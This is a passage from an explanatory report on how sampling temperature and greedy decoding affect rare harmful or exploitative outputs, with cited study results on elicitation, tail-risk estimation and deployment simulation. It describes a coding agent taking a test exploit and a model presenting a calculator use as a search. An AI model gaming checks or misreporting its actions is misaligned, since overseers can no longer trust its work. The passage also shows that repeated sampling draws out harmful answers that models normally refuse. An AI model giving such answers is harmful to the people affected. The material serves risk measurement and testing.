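| 0.1 | 5.3% | 0.33 | B | 0.9 |
| 0.03 | 36% | −3.1 | B | 0.9 |
| 0.025 | 53% | −4.8 | A | −10 |
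| 0.02 | 75% | −7.3 | A | −10 |

As the temperature τ falls from 0.03 to 0.025, the sampled policy does somewhat worse, while always taking the most likely action goes from the best possible result to the worst. Taking the most likely action brings back the sudden jumps that the entropy bonus or KL penalty smoothed out. With the uniform reference policy, the most likely action is A at every temperature, and taking it always does worse than sampling.

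Testers can also catch a failure more easily if the agent always takes its most likely action. If that action is the exploit on some task, one test of that task will reveal it. If the agent samples and takes the exploit 1.5% of the time, 20 tests will miss it about 74% of the time. The most likely action is also easier for people to predict, which is part of McMahan's case for deterministic policies.

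### Sampling temperature in language models

Language models have a second temperature, which developers can change after training. This sampling temperature, T, raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 1 the model samples from its trained probabilities. In the limit as T approaches zero, it always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

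If we treat a whole repair as one action, sampling at temperature 0.5 squares the coding agent's probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. For the agent trained at τ = 1, this lowers the exploit's probability from 1.5% to 0.04%, and the chance of at least one exploit in 100 tasks from 77% to 4%. For the agent trained at τ = 0.02, it raises the exploit's probability from 75% to 90%.

When answers are many tokens long, as real ones are, greedy decoding can pick an answer that the model would rarely give when sampling. Suppose an exploit is 100 tokens long and each token has a probability of 95.5% given the tokens before it. Sampling produces the complete exploit only about 1% of the time, but greedy decoding produces it every time because each of its tokens is the most likely one.

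Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured what repeated sampling brings out. They put 313 harmful requests, with no tricks to get round the models' safety training, to five models. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer, according to an automated judge:

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples at T = 1 |
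|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3, 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The comparison shows that a persistent user can get harmful answers to many requests that a model normally refuses. An exactly deterministic model would give such a user the same refusal every time. Because the comparison is between one attempt and 10,000, it doesn't show that a single sampled answer is much more dangerous than a greedy one.

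In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) had four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answer 876 harmful requests five times at each sampling temperature (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). A judge model marked each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The share of requests whose five answers did not all get the same mark rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1.

Yet full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that sampling at higher temperatures may produce less coherent answers that fail to engage with the request. Sampling may also lower compliance by adding refusals to requests that a model usually grants. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to each of nine requests 2% of the time and to a tenth 60% of the time. Sampling gives harmful answers 7.8% of the time on average, while always giving the more common kind of answer does so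 only for the tenth request, or 10% of the time. If the rate for the nine requests were 5% instead, sampling would be slightly worse, at 10.5%.

The average matters less when a user can try again. Larsen looked at the 454 model-request pairs in which the model complied at least once. In the median pair, a user would need about two attempts to get a compliant answer.

Greedy decoding (temperature 0) was not fully deterministic. Llama 3.1 gave the same answer all five times for 73% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 for only 18%. The answers probably varied because of rounding differences when graphics chips process requests in batches. Some marks also changed because the judge sometimes marked identical texts differently.

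### Rare failures at scale

Rare failures still occur without sampling noise because users send different prompts. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used greedy decoding and looked for extremely long or repetitive answers. They generated prompts from a fixed random distribution, kept those that produced the worst answers, searched among similar prompts, and repeated this with a stricter threshold. If a tenth of the prompts pass each of three successive thresholds, the combined probability is one in a thousand, and a few hundred tests can estimate it. They found severe behaviour in all twelve models. The prompts were artificial, so the probabilities help to compare models but don't estimate how often users would see such answers.

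For a model that samples, each query has its own probability of producing a given behaviour. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability. If queries 1 to n have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that the behaviour appears at least once is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

A few queries can account for nearly all of this risk. If 999 queries each have a probability of one in a million and one has a probability of 5%, the total is 5.1%.

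Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities grow in a regular way with the number of queries. They convert each probability p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The forecasts depend heavily on which queries are in the small set.

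Angell and colleagues estimate the probability for a single query by importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful answers common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. For the coding agent, testers could use a version that takes the exploit half the time and count each exploit as 0.03 of an exploit, which recovers the 1.5%. With 500 samples, the method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also found that an innocent rewording of a request can change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

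These small numbers matter because people query language models billions of times a day. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. That means one harmful answer a day on average, and at least one on about 63% of days.

Developers can also replay real conversations with a new model before releasing it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI with GPT-5-series models in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Their largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real figure was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real environments, especially in how tools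 behaved.

Simulating deployment can't reliably detect failures rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million, but would happen about 100 times in a billion real ones.

Testers need examples of a rare failure to study it. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for producing realistic examples of a chosen behaviour from a model's own distribution. No earlier training method beat the simple baseline of sampling until there are enough genuine examples to train a copy of the model on. That baseline requires a lot of sampling when the behaviour is very rare.

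### Who sets the sampling temperature

Larsen recommends lower sampling temperatures for safety-critical applications. Users of some leading models can no longer follow this advice. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1, because lower settings may cause looping or worse performance on complex reasoning. Eshra and colleagues also measured repetition, among other failures, under greedy decoding, but they did not test whether sampling would have reduced it.

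OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature the user sets. Schmalbach, a software developer, reports from Google's documentation that Gemini 3.6 Flash also ignores it and that later generations will reject requests that include it. Developers who need to rule out a rare answer from such models have to check each output before anyone acts on it.
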